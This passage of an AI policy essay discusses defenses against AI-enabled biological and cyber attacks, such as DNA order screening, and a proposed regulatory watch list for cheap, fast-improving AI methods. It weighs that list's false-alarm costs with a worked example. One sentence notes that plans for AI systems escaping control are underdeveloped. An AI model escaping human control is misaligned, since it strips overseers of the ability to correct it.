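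In the second half of its June plan, Anthropic asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, "wherever the capability originates". The measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and repairing the software behind critical infrastructure. DNA screening is similar to the way nuclear inspectors measure uranium, because it checks a physical step common to many routes to a biological weapon, whichever AI gave the advice. These defenses take years to build, so governments would have to pay for them before knowing what threats they faced. They are also incomplete, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that the plans for dealing with AI systems that escape control, or that automate AI research, are much less developed.

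### Watching what looks inferior

One remedy, drawn from disruption theory, is to watch newcomers that do badly on the usual measures but serve a group of users well and are improving fast. A regulator could keep a list of such technologies and compare each one's abilities with the level that would be dangerous, instead of with the best language model. Heim and Koessler accepted that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expected other regulations to deal with part of the problem. Keeping a list would make someone responsible for looking for these models.

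The theory's record as a forecasting method is thin. Even after a lesson in the theory, the students who judged Intel's ventures would have picked failures about 17 times in 20, and Christensen's own forecasts went wrong in both directions. All of these forecasts were about commercial success, not danger. Sood and Tellis also found that technologies improve irregularly, which would make it hard to tell which ones on the list were improving fast.

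Even a good screen would produce many false alarms, because so few new methods matter. Suppose researchers publish 200 candidates a year and one of them will become dangerous. The screen catches 80% of dangerous methods and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

expected correct flags = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

expected false alarms = 199 × 0.1 = 19.9

The regulator would investigate about 25 harmless methods for every dangerous one it caught. If a first look cost $50,000, the program would cost about $1 million a year, which is very little compared with a catastrophe that causes $1 billion of damage. But if every flag brought legal duties costing a developer $2 million, start-ups and universities would pay about $40 million a year, almost all of it for harmless work. Sacks's objection would then be strong. It makes more sense for a flag to trigger a cheap test of the method at several sizes, and to impose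 legal duties only if the results are worrying.

A watch list would work best for methods that researchers publish and improve over several years, but Byrnes does not expect the dangerous method to develop that way. The regulator would also have to decide whether to publish the list, since naming a cheap and promising route to powerful AI could encourage more people to try it.
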